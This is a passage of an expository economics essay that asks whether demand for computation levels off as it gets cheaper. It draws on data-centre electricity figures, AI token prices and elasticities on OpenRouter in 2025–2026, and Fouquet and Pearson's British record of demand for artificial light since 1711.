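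Market maturity probably explains more of the slowdown. The Swiss regulator attributes traffic growth mainly to subscribers moving to newer generations of mobile technology. Each subscriber can make a given move only once, and half of all mobile data already travels over 5G, the newest generation in wide use. Ericsson also lists changes in tariffs and smartphone sales among the factors that affect growth.

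Technical improvements could also slow traffic growth without people watching less video. Caching, which stores copies of popular videos close to viewers, reduces the load on long-distance links but does little for mobile traffic, because the video still has to cross the mobile network to reach the phone. Better compression does reduce mobile traffic, since newer video formats deliver the same picture with less data. These formats take more computation to encode and decode, so a slowdown caused by compression would be another case of the substitution effect, with computation replacing network capacity.

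### A plateau in electricity use

As device sales levelled off, more computing moved to data centres, and many analysts assumed that data centres' electricity use was rising rapidly. No government or agency compiled worldwide statistics, and analysts commonly scaled up an old estimate in line with internet traffic or investment. Some concluded that electricity use had doubled in a decade.

In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi, Lei and colleagues (2020) instead worked from the bottom up. They estimated how many servers, storage drives and network devices were installed in each type of data centre and how much electricity each device used, then added the electricity for cooling and other overheads. This method needs far more data than scaling up, but it can capture efficiency gains that a forecast based on traffic would miss.

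Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, summarise the results for 2010 to 2018:

| Measure | Change, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 25 times |
| Internet traffic | more than 10 times |
| Applications running on servers | more than 6 times |
| Electricity use | up 6 percent |

In 2018 the world's data centres used about 205 terawatt-hours, or 1 percent of all electricity. The electricity needed to run one application had fallen by more than 80 percent since 2010, or about a fifth each year.

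Masanet and Lei give three reasons for the plateau in data centres' electricity use. Servers and storage drives became more efficient. Operators adopted virtualisation, software that lets several applications share one server, so fewer machines sat nearly idle. Most applications also moved from small server rooms to very large data centres with much better cooling. The last two gains are limited, because servers can't be used beyond their full capacity and the electricity used for cooling can't fall below zero. Another plateau would therefore have to rely much more on better chips.

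Whether this period counts against the Jevons effect depends on why use grew. A sixfold rise in applications slightly more than offset a 5.7-fold fall in the electricity each one needed. If efficiency had caused all of that growth, the implied elasticity would be about 1.03, just over the Jevons threshold of one. But the number of internet users was also growing, which would have increased demand for online services even if servers had not improved. Allowing for this brings the elasticity below one, so efficiency gains probably did not raise total electricity use in these years.

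The plateau is only an estimate. *How much energy do data centers use?*, by the co-author of a review of 258 published estimates, finds just two research groups with credible global models. For 2020, Masanet's group estimated 196 terawatt-hours and the researcher Ralph Hintemann estimated 400. The two groups count differently, so the higher figure does not show that use had doubled since 2010. But the gap means that nobody knows the level well, and a sixfold rise in applications is much easier to be confident about than a 6 percent rise in electricity use.

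Even so, these years clearly show the difference between the two readings of "more computation". Data centres carried out far more operations but took hardly any more electricity from other users.

### Electricity use climbs with AI

Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that demand, particularly from AI, might start to outpace efficiency. This had already happened in the United States. In its 2024 report on American data centres, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory dates the change to about 2017, when servers with specialised AI chips became numerous enough to affect total electricity use. It estimated that the data centres used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014, 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. The rise of about 30 percent between 2014 and 2018 suggests that the plateau was already ending in the largest market while the worldwide total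 still looked flat.

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Use by those built mainly for AI rose by 50 percent. Total electricity use grew by 3 percent, to 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7 percent of it. The IEA expects their use to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3 percent of the total. Its forecast a year earlier, in *Energy demand from AI*, was almost the same. Investment has boomed since then, but shortages of chips and grid connections have made faster growth in the next few years less likely.

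Efficiency kept improving in this period. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, faster than any efficiency gain in the history of energy. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 1 percent of the electricity data centres use today.

Total electricity use rose anyway, because more people used AI and for more demanding tasks. Generating a video, reasoning at length or working through a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than giving a simple text answer. If the energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI data centres used 50 percent more electricity, they did the equivalent of 15 times as much work. Attributing all of that growth to efficiency, as in the calculation for 2010 to 2018, gives an elasticity of about 1.2.

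This pattern is consistent with a Jevons effect, but the calculation again overstates how much efficiency contributed. AI models became more capable during the year, and the main providers reported three times as many active users. Many of those people presumably came for the better models and would have come even without the efficiency gains. Some of the electricity also went into training new models rather than answering users' questions. Efficiency and total use rose together after AI took off, but how much of the growth in use came from efficiency is still unknown.

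The heavier tasks show why a limit on attention need not limit computation. A person can read only so many answers in a day, but the computation behind each answer can grow a thousandfold without taking more of the reader's time. Users see a small part of a reasoning model's work and may be glad to have it do more, whereas the data delivered by video streaming rises with the hours watched and the detail visible.

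Computing could also move back from data centres to personal computers. Ubrani and Bouchard report growing interest in running AI on personal computers as renting computation in data centres gets more expensive. If computing does move back, data-centre growth might slow while total computation kept rising, and a chart of data centres alone would mislead, as charts of phone and computer sales do now.

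APNIC's article argues that the largest technology companies are building AI data centres to occupy the market before competitors can, and are pushing services onto customers instead of responding to demand. This objection applies to spending on buildings and chips. Five companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and part of that is a bet on future customers, as was the fibre-optic cable that lay unused in 2002. The electricity figures are harder to dismiss, because an idle server uses much less power than a busy one. But companies also keep servers busy training models to stay ahead of their rivals, and the electricity figures include that work along with the work customers asked for.

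## Language-model tokens, 2023 to 2026

Businesses that build a language model into their own software usually pay for it by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Token sales are the best evidence so far of how buyers respond when AI gets cheaper, because each sale has a price and a quantity and covers only work that a customer wanted done. Figures for data-centre electricity combine customers' requests with developers' own training runs.

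Sellers charge for the tokens a customer sends and, usually at a higher rate, for the tokens the model produces. Much of the public data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. Its customers are mostly app developers and young firms, and in late 2025 they used nearly half their tokens for programming, so they are not typical of AI users in general.

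### One model, many sellers

Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run these open-weight models and sell access. Some popular ones have more than 20 sellers, whose prices differ and change from day to day. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used these price differences to estimate the price elasticity of demand for tokens. When two companies sell the same model on the same day, differences in model capability cannot explain why one outsells the other.

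Demirer and colleagues had 32,539 observations, each covering one seller's sales of one model on one day. Their estimate depended on what they held constant:

| Held constant | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 |
| Date and model | 1.08 |
| Each model on each date, and each seller of each model | 1.11 |

The first estimate is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers, which hides part of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues prefer the last estimate. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so a price cut could either raise or lower a seller's revenue. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for many requests, based partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from buyers' decisions.

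An elasticity of 1.11 seems low for companies selling the same model, and the elasticity for the whole market must be lower still, because a seller that cuts its price takes some of its added sales from other sellers. Suppose two companies each sell 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 12 million more, 9 million of them to its rival's customers. If both companies make the same cut, neither takes customers from the other, and each sells only about 3 million more. The elasticity is about 1.1 for one company acting alone and about 0.3 for the two together.

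The 9 million in this example is invented, and Demirer and colleagues do not estimate the real number. But they conclude that the market-wide elasticity is probably below one in the short run, which would rule out a Jevons effect. They draw no conclusion about the long run, because firms take time to adopt language models.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found a far lower elasticity, about 0.06, in 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter. Across models, a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more total use. They describe demand as relatively insensitive to price, though they do not try to establish cause.

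Their chart compares different models, whereas a demand curve shows how much of the same thing people would buy at different prices. In their data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, and was used about 9,000 times as much. Claude was popular because it was better, which also let Anthropic charge more. Demirer and colleagues' estimates nearly doubled once they stopped comparing different models.

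### Better models at the same price

According to Demirer and colleagues, the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid showed no clear trend during 2025. It stayed near $1 per million input tokens and varied between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

Customers had moved to better models. Demirer and colleagues rated models on an index that combines eight benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 0.24 on this index. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 by the end of the year.

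The price trend for language models depends on the unit of measurement, as it did for computers, whose price fell much faster after economists adjusted for quality. The price per token was roughly flat in 2025, so the rapid growth in use that year can't have been a response to cheaper tokens. The price of a given level of capability collapsed, but the quantity of capability is hard to define. Demirer and colleagues warn that a point on their capability index has no fixed economic value. Without a unit of capability, the price elasticity of demand for it can't be calculated.

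Many customers chose models weaker than the best available. In late 2025 the models they used had an average score of 0.51 for programming but only 0.32 for translation, where they paid an average of 17 cents per million tokens sent. Nine-tenths of all tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the best scored above 0.7. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) found a similar pattern in the late summer of 2026. About 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3 percent to models costing $5 or more. The expensive models had a larger share of spending than of tokens, but for a lot of work people seem to find a certain level of quality good enough and to pay little or nothing extra for more.

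Two launches in February 2025 suggest that cheaper models may raise total use more than better ones do. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous version fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, and its growth seems to have added to total use. This is weak evidence, since most launches in 2025 did not noticeably shift total use from its trend.

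### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three versions, Luna, Terra and Sol. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers could buy Luna and Terra at half price. Three days into the sale, OpenAI cut the list price of Luna by 80 percent and of Terra by 20 percent, which brought the total reductions to 90 and 60 percent. Sol stayed at full price, so it gives some idea of what would have happened without a discount.

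OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the sale with the 19 days before it. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures and are approximate because they assume the full price reductions applied from the first day.

| Version | Price | Tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | down 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
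| Terra | down 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | unchanged | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

Spending on Luna and Terra rose as their prices fell, but their customers could have come from any of the hundreds of other models. Their combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 percent to 7.8 percent. Other developers' share fell by 5.3 percentage points, about three-quarters of that gain, and OpenAI's other models lost the rest.

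The other developers' loss of share, which OpenRouter describes as competitive displacement, does not show that they lost customers. They had 93 percent of the tokens before the sale, so their share would have fallen even if customers had used every extra Luna and Terra token for new work. Use of most major developers' models rose, although use of Anthropic's did not.

Total use is a better test of whether the discounts raised demand. OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share of the site rose from 7.1 to 12.4 percent, so total tokens on the site grew by at most about 15 percent. Paid use of OpenRouter grew by about a quarter in an average 19-day period in 2026, so any increase in total demand from the discounts was too small to distinguish from ordinary growth.

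Use after the sale is even harder to explain by price. OpenAI's list-price cuts remained, but OpenRouter's half-price offer ended, so the price of both models doubled. Even so, daily use over the next six days averaged 1.38 times its level during the sale. Only about a third of the more than 100,000 customers who had tried the models kept using them, and OpenRouter attributes the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

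Firms had presumably used the sale to test the models and then moved big jobs onto them. The elasticities in the table therefore partly reflect firms discovering how well the models worked. A discount can lead a customer to try a product that it would have bought at the old price had it known the product's quality.

### Spending levels off in the autumn

Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price per token fell by 83 percent, so spending grew 7.6-fold. If falling prices had caused all of this growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.2.

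OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth (through 16 November). In the four weeks ending on that date, customers used 39 percent more tokens than in the previous four weeks, but their spending did not grow.

Spending stayed flat while token use rose by 39 percent, so the average price must have fallen by about 28 percent. The price elasticity of demand was approaching one. Some commentators misread this, including Kedrosky (2026), who wrote in *Chart of the Day* that the elasticity "falls ever closer to zero". At an elasticity of zero, customers would have used no more tokens than before, and their spending would have dropped by 28 percent along with the price.

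An elasticity of zero would be quantity saturation. Flat spending with rising use is spending saturation if it lasts, but four weeks is a very short time to judge by.

Broader figures also suggest an elasticity near one. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years earlier, and that prices have fallen almost as fast. Dubach concludes that cheaper tokens do not by themselves increase AI companies' revenue. Google also gained users and improved its models over those two years, so the response to price alone was probably weaker than this comparison suggests.

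The same problem affects OpenRouter's measure if it simply compares price with use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true elasticity is always 0.8 and that new customers and better models raise use by 50 percent every quarter regardless of price. If prices fall by 10 percent in a quarter, use rises by 63 percent and the apparent elasticity is 4.6. If they fall by 60 percent, use roughly triples and the apparent elasticity is 1.2.

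So a drop in elasticity like the one from 5.5 to 1.2 could happen without any change in how customers respond to prices. Price indexes fit this explanation reasonably well. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that the research firm Silicon Data's index of the average price paid peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and had fallen below $1 by late October, so most of the fall came after the quarter with the very high elasticity.

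### What the average price measures

The average price paid can fall even if no seller changes a price. A firm that moves a job from a model costing $5 per million tokens to one costing 50 cents lowers both the average price and its own spending.

The average price that customers paid for large models was 39 percent lower in November 2026 than in October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) tracked the listed prices of 374 paid models daily that month and found that 83 percent never changed, while the others had 129 cuts and 123 increases. One cut to a very popular model could affect the average more than a hundred changes to little-used ones, but most of the fall more likely came from customers moving to cheaper models, some of them newly released.

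As prices fell during 2025, customers bought better models, so the average price hardly moved. In the second half of 2026, many of them seem to have decided that a cheaper model was good enough. Anyone who calculates an elasticity as if sellers set the average price will misinterpret both periods, because the average also depends on which models customers choose.

An earlier error in the opposite direction was to treat a rise in the average price per token as a rise in total spending. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called it "Jevons paradox in action." The figure came from Silicon Data's index, which has "expenditure" in its name but tracks the average price per token. Customers were paying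 twice as much for each token, mainly, it seems, because they had moved to more expensive models. Total spending may well have doubled too, but the index does not measure it.

Growth in token counts can overstate growth in computation. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, repeatedly goes back over its earlier text. Sellers store much of that text instead of running it through the model again, and they charge far less for it. The stored tokens still count toward the total, although they need very little computation. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that they help explain the fall in prices. Smaller models also carry out fewer operations per token than larger ones. The computation behind OpenRouter's 44-fold rise in tokens therefore probably grew much less than 44-fold.

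### What businesses spend

Ramp, which manages spending for American businesses, can see what its customers pay for AI from many suppliers. Their monthly AI spending quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026, according to Ramp (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that by September the effective price these firms paid per token was 41 percent lower than in March. Phillips found that their spending was flat in August and September while their token use kept rising.

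Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending rose 1.65 percent in October to a new peak. Ramp's customers had not cut their budgets, but their spending had stopped growing as fast as it had the year before, at least for a few months.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that spending growth is slowing fastest at the companies that use AI most. He said a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of the work. Spending among the top 1 percent of firms still rose in October.

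The remark is some evidence against the claim that buyers always want more. If experience with AI kept revealing valuable new uses, the most experienced firms should be the last to hold back. But there are more ordinary explanations. Heavy users had been growing fastest, so they had the most room to slow down. They also had the largest bills, and so the most to gain from hiring engineers to move work onto cheaper models. Their token use may still be growing quickly.

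When token prices fall, large enterprises tend to keep the savings, while growing companies whose products are built around AI tend to use more tokens, according to 中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenRouter's research. The Hicks–Marshall rule predicts such a difference, since a large enterprise often has a fixed amount of paperwork to process, but a young AI company also gets the output effect.

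Ramp's data also show when businesses use their tokens. If agents were working around the clock without supervision, about one-seventh (14 percent) of each week's use would fall on a Sunday. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) found that the Sunday share was 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card purchases. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

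Sunday use may well have grown in absolute terms, since it would have if total use rose by more than 56 percent. An employee can also start an agent on a weekday morning that uses millions of tokens by the afternoon. But the timing suggests that these purchases depend on how many tasks employees think of and have time to check. For now, then, token sales reflect what people want done and give little evidence of machines deciding for themselves how much computation to use.

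### Chips get dearer while tokens get cheaper

AI companies charge for tokens, and their largest cost is computation, for which they buy or rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Phillips reports that GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell.

AI companies can need more chips even when their customers' bills are flat. Customers' requests take more computing time in total if the number of tokens grows faster than the time per token shrinks. The companies also need chips to train new models, and customers do not pay for that training directly.

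Rising chip rents are therefore better evidence of strong demand than token counts. AI companies wanted more chip time even as it became more expensive, so this was not a Jevons effect driven by cheaper chip time. It more closely resembles the memory shortage that hit phone makers in 2026.

Phillips argues that providing AI already costs more than customers pay for it, and that the gap is widening. He attributes the fall in token prices partly to cheaper open-weight models and partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, investors are covering part of the cost of customers' tokens, and some of the 44-fold growth reflects that subsidy. Customers would presumably use fewer tokens if prices covered the full cost.

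Investment in data centres is much weaker evidence of current demand. The largest American cloud companies were on course to spend $800 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, and Goldman Sachs forecast another $1.1 trillion for 2027. They were committing this money while their business customers' spending on tokens was levelling off, and part of it, as in 2025, was a bet on future demand. Shareholders had become less confident in that bet by late November, when shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, were nearly 48 percent below their October high, according to 中财网.

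Chip rentals reflect present use more closely, since a company that rents by the hour can stop when it has no work for the chips. Some companies, though, rent chips in anticipation of future demand. A developer that rents thousands of GPUs to train a model uses all of them, but learns only after launch whether anyone wants to buy the model's tokens.

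## Artificial light, a good with a longer record

Seventy years of computing is a short record for judging whether demand levels off. Artificial light has a longer one. Like computing, it fell in price by orders of magnitude while its use multiplied. Economists can trace both its price and its use in Britain since 1711, which is long enough to see how buyers behaved after light became cheap.

### The price of light

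For light, people have bought tallow, gas, kerosene and electricity, whose prices are hard to compare. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, therefore calculated the price of the light itself. The unit is the lumen-hour, the light a one-lumen source gives in an hour. A wax candle emits about 13 lumens and a 60-watt filament bulb about 700.

The price of light is the price of energy divided by the amount of light a lamp produces per unit of energy. A 15-watt compact fluorescent bulb emits about 800 lumens, so it produces 4.6 times as much light per unit of electricity as the filament bulb. Switching to it cuts the price of each unit of light by 78 percent at the same electricity price.

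Better lamps account for most of the long-run fall in the price of light. According to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, energy for lighting became 10 times cheaper between 1300 and 2000, while lighting became nearly 1,400 times more efficient. Nordhaus calculates that ordinary price indexes, which miss most of this improvement, have overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

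Light is easier to measure over centuries than computation, because a lumen in 1711 was the same as a lumen today, whereas Nordhaus had to link several different tests of computing power. But lumens don't measure smoke, the risk of fire or the convenience of a switch, and improvements in these may explain some of the growth in demand that economists attribute to cheaper light.

### Britain since 1711

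Fouquet and Pearson assembled the British record of lighting prices and quantities in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012). Their candle prices come from market towns and from the accounts of institutions such as Eton College and the Navy. Gas prices start in 1823, petroleum prices in 1857 and electricity prices in 1898. For quantities, they used estimates of candle consumption up to 1830 and then sales of gas, petroleum and electricity.

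They had to estimate how much of each fuel people used for lighting. For electricity, they had direct figures only for 1924 to 1949 and for 1997, and filled in the other years. They then converted each fuel into lumen-hours, using Nordhaus's estimates of lamp efficiency and a simple model of how quickly new lamps replaced old ones.

The table gives their results in pounds of the year 2000. The last two columns follow from their figures for price, use and income.

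| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1711 | £15,000 | 1,200 | £18 | 1.2% |
| 1750 | £14,500 | 1,300 | £19 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

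Use of artificial light per person rose about 12,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, when it was equivalent to two 60-watt filament bulbs per person burning day and night. These figures are uncertain. Fouquet and Pearson's earlier paper, *Seven centuries of energy services*, put the rise at 6,500-fold, but a twofold error is small compared with the rise itself.

British spending on light peaked around 1900. In 2000, the average Briton spent about as much on light as in 1850, although their income was eleven times as large.

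### How the elasticities changed

Incomes rose along with use, so Fouquet and Pearson also estimated the income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when income rises by one percent. Use, price and income all have long trends, and two such series can look related by coincidence. Fouquet and Pearson therefore tested whether the three series were related over the long run, and used a statistical model designed for series that are.

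They fitted the model separately to every 50-year period from 1715–65 to 1958–2008. The estimate for any year is the average over all the periods that include it. These are some of their averages by decade:

| Decade beginning | Price elasticity | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1800 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1840 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1860 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1890 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1900 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
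| 1940 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 1970 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1990 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2000 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

By these estimates, light had a Jevons effect until about 1900. In the twentieth century, more efficient lamps saved energy, though extra use cancelled roughly half the expected saving. The price elasticity recovered somewhat after the 1940s, but the income elasticity kept falling for most of the century. By the end of the century, a richer household bought hardly any more light than a poorer one.

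Fouquet and Pearson link the Victorian rise to wider access and new uses. Gas reached the middle classes from the 1840s. Kerosene lamps, which needed no pipes, reached poorer households from the 1860s, and coin-operated gas meters followed in the 1890s. Once a room was bright enough, people could work, study or entertain in it at night, where dim light had allowed little more than chores. Later generations took these activities for granted and spent extra income on other things.

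This explanation is plausible, but it makes the price elasticity harder to interpret. A family that bought its first gas lamp because the mains had reached its street was not responding only to price. The model includes neither the spread of gas mains nor the cost of lamps, so its estimates of the effects of price and income probably include some of the effect of these two factors.

For periods around 1850 to 1870, the model also produced large negative income elasticities, implying that richer people bought far less light. Fouquet and Pearson could not explain these results and left them out. The estimated price elasticity peaked in the same years, so the figure of 1.7 is less reliable than the later ones.

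The eighteenth-century figures are also hard to reconcile with the record. The price of light fell by 45 percent between 1750 and 1800, which at an elasticity of 1.2 should have roughly doubled use. Use per person fell instead, and the slight drop in incomes was not nearly large enough to explain why.

Fouquet and Pearson acknowledge that the elasticities may be artefacts of their method, and they offer a simpler check. Use per person rose more than 220-fold in the nineteenth century but only 50-fold in the twentieth. If both elasticities had always been one, it would have risen less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. Demand must therefore have become much less responsive between the two centuries, whatever the exact elasticities in any decade.

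### A constant share of income?

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World's Appetite for Light*, reached a different conclusion from partly the same data. They combined the British estimates with figures for the United States, China, Europe, the former Soviet Union and other regions, and with an estimate for people who had no electricity. All 17 data points, from 1700 to 2006, fit one formula quite closely:

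light used per person = 0.0072 × income per person ÷ price of light

Under this formula, people always spend 0.72 percent of their income on light, and both elasticities equal one. Tsao and colleagues found no evidence that demand for light was saturating, even in rich countries.

The two papers can disagree because the formula covers such a wide range of light use. Use per person varies 230,000-fold across the data, and a several-fold error looks small on a chart of that range. Tsao and colleagues put the share of income spent on light between 0.39 and 1.30 percent. They call this more than threefold range infinitesimal by comparison, but it is large when trying to determine whether spending is rising or falling.

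Their own figures imply that the British spent about 2.1 percent of income on light in 1900 and 0.3 percent in 2000. They put light use in 2000 at 46 million lumen-hours per Briton, compared with Fouquet and Pearson's 13 million, but the share of income falls steeply during the twentieth century with either figure. They also acknowledge that the share may fall slightly as countries get richer.

Fouquet and Pearson object that the elasticities are unlikely to have stayed at one through such different stages of economic development. Their estimates are a better guide to how demand changes over time, because a single formula for all periods gives only an average. A century of high elasticity followed by a century of low elasticity would also produce an average near one.

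The two papers' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Tsao and colleagues looked for a levelling off in the amount of light people use, and British use was still higher in 2000 than in 1950, although Fouquet and Pearson describe the last quarter of the century as relatively flat. The papers disagree about whether spending on light keeps pace with income. Both papers' figures show that it did not in twentieth-century Britain, where spending per person fell while incomes rose more than fourfold.

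Tsao and colleagues also asked what the upper limit on light use might be. They broke use down into the brightness of people's surroundings, the hours they spend in the light and the area they light up. Americans in 2001 used enough light to keep about 46 square metres per person at office brightness for all 16 waking hours. The hours can hardly increase, but an overcast day is ten times as bright as an office, and people might light far larger areas, including streets and parks. The limit could therefore be a hundred or more times American use in 2001.

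### Electricity use after LEDs

Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) offered a test of these ideas. If people spend a constant share of income on light, and energy is nearly the whole cost, more efficient lamps save no energy, because people buy more light until they are spending as much as before. In *LEDs promise brighter future, not necessarily greener*, published in 2010 before LEDs had spread, Tsao told Singer that there might be little reason to expect people to respond differently this time. His group projected that by 2030 the world could use ten times as much light and twice as much energy to produce it.

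American lighting used about 700 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2010, according to LightNOW's *DOE Report Characterizes Lighting Market* (2012), and 641 in 2015, according to Buildings' *US DOE Publishes Lighting Market Characterization Documenting SSL March*. Over those five years, the average efficiency of installed lighting rose from 39 to 51 lumens per watt, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *2015 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization*. These figures imply that Americans used about a fifth more light with 8 percent less electricity. If the price of electricity had not changed, the price elasticity of demand for light would be about 0.7, though economic growth probably accounts for some of the increase in light use.

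LEDs rose from 8 percent of installed lighting in 2015 to 48 percent in 2020. Homes and commercial buildings used 244 terawatt-hours for lighting in 2020, according to US Lighting Trends' *DOE Releases 2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization Report*. The 2010 count was 524 terawatt-hours. The two counts may differ in method, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than half. If people had spent a constant share of their income on electricity for lighting, its use should have grown with the economy unless electricity became much more expensive.

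Household electricity use for lighting also fell in Britain, by about a third between 2002 and 2017, to 14 terawatt-hours, according to the Open University's *Energy in buildings*. These figures come from models, and the government revised its method in 2025 to capture more of the saving from efficient bulbs, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Consumption in the UK 2025 Methodology Note* (2025). Household electricity use for all purposes was 96.2 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 2.6 percent on the year but still 7.1 percent below 2019, according to the department's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 5* (2026). The department credits efficient lighting and appliances with some of the longer decline.

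Britain is a weaker test than the United States because light may not have become much cheaper there. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* puts the price at £2.15 per million lumen-hours in 2023, only 14 percent less than Fouquet and Pearson's figure for 2000. Higher electricity prices presumably offset most of the savings from better lamps. If light costs almost as much as before, households have little reason to use more of it.

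So far, electricity use for lighting has fallen where LEDs have spread. But LEDs may yet lead to uses that take decades to spread, as gas did. The lighting counts also leave out one large new use, the screens of phones and televisions, because they cover only lamps that light rooms or streets.

### The view from 1850

An economist in 1850 with Fouquet and Pearson's figures up to that date would have seen no sign of a limit to demand for light. Between 1800 and 1850, the price of light fell by two-thirds and use per person rose twelvefold. Spending nearly quadrupled, although average income fell. Comparing the two years gives an elasticity of 2.2.

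The price then fell another thousandfold by 2000. At an elasticity of 2.2, use per person would have risen about four-million-fold, and the average Briton would have spent some £140,000 a year on light, eight times the average income. Use actually rose a thousandfold. A more cautious estimate, starting from 1711, gives an elasticity of about 1.4, which would still have predicted nearly 13 times as much light as people used.

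Both would have been right that people would use far more light as it got cheaper, and right for another fifty years that people would spend more on it. An economist in 1800 would have made the opposite mistake, concluding that demand for light was satisfied just before its greatest expansion, because the price had nearly halved in fifty years and use per person had not risen.

The computing record supports the same kind of inference as the record of light did in 1850. It is good evidence that people will carry out more operations as the price falls, but much weaker evidence about how much they will spend. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity of demand for light stayed above one for about 150 years, then dropped below it within a decade or so. Most estimates for computers before 2000 were also above one, but they are weak evidence about the next fifty years. A steady share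 of spending, such as business investment in computers had after the mid-1980s, is also weak evidence, because light took about 2 percent of British incomes in both 1850 and 1900 but only about 0.2 percent by 2000.

Demand for computing looks more durable than demand for light if the comparison uses price falls instead of years. By the time the elasticity of demand for light dropped below one, light was about 60 times cheaper than in 1750. Computation became nearly 200 billion times cheaper between the 1940s and the early 2000s, and its share of the American capital stock still rose.

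One reason may be that light serves human eyes directly, so brightness, waking hours and living space all limit its use. In computing, by contrast, one program's output can be another's input without anyone looking at either, and engineers use computers to design faster computers. Light had a weak version of this feedback, since people who could work after dark might earn more and buy more light. But Fouquet and Pearson tested for it and found that income affected the use of light and not the reverse, as they expected because lighting was such a small part of the economy.

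If the loop is stronger for computation than for light, the elasticity of demand for computation need not decline as it did for light, but a chain of computations still has to end in something a buyer wants.

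## Weather forecasting, chess and other fixed objectives

When light and computing got cheaper, people found new uses for them. Weather forecasting and computer chess, by contrast, come close to having fixed objectives, meaning goals that do not change as computation gets cheaper. Weather services have been trying to predict the next few days' weather since the 1950s, and chess programs have only ever had to win games. The use of computation in these two fields is therefore better evidence about a machine pursuing a single goal than the spending of households or ordinary firms.

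### Steady gains from exponential growth

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects records of performance and computation in five fields. For each field, it fits a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computation, so the slope gives the performance gain from a tenfold increase in computation.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computation | Variation explained |
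|---|---|---|---|
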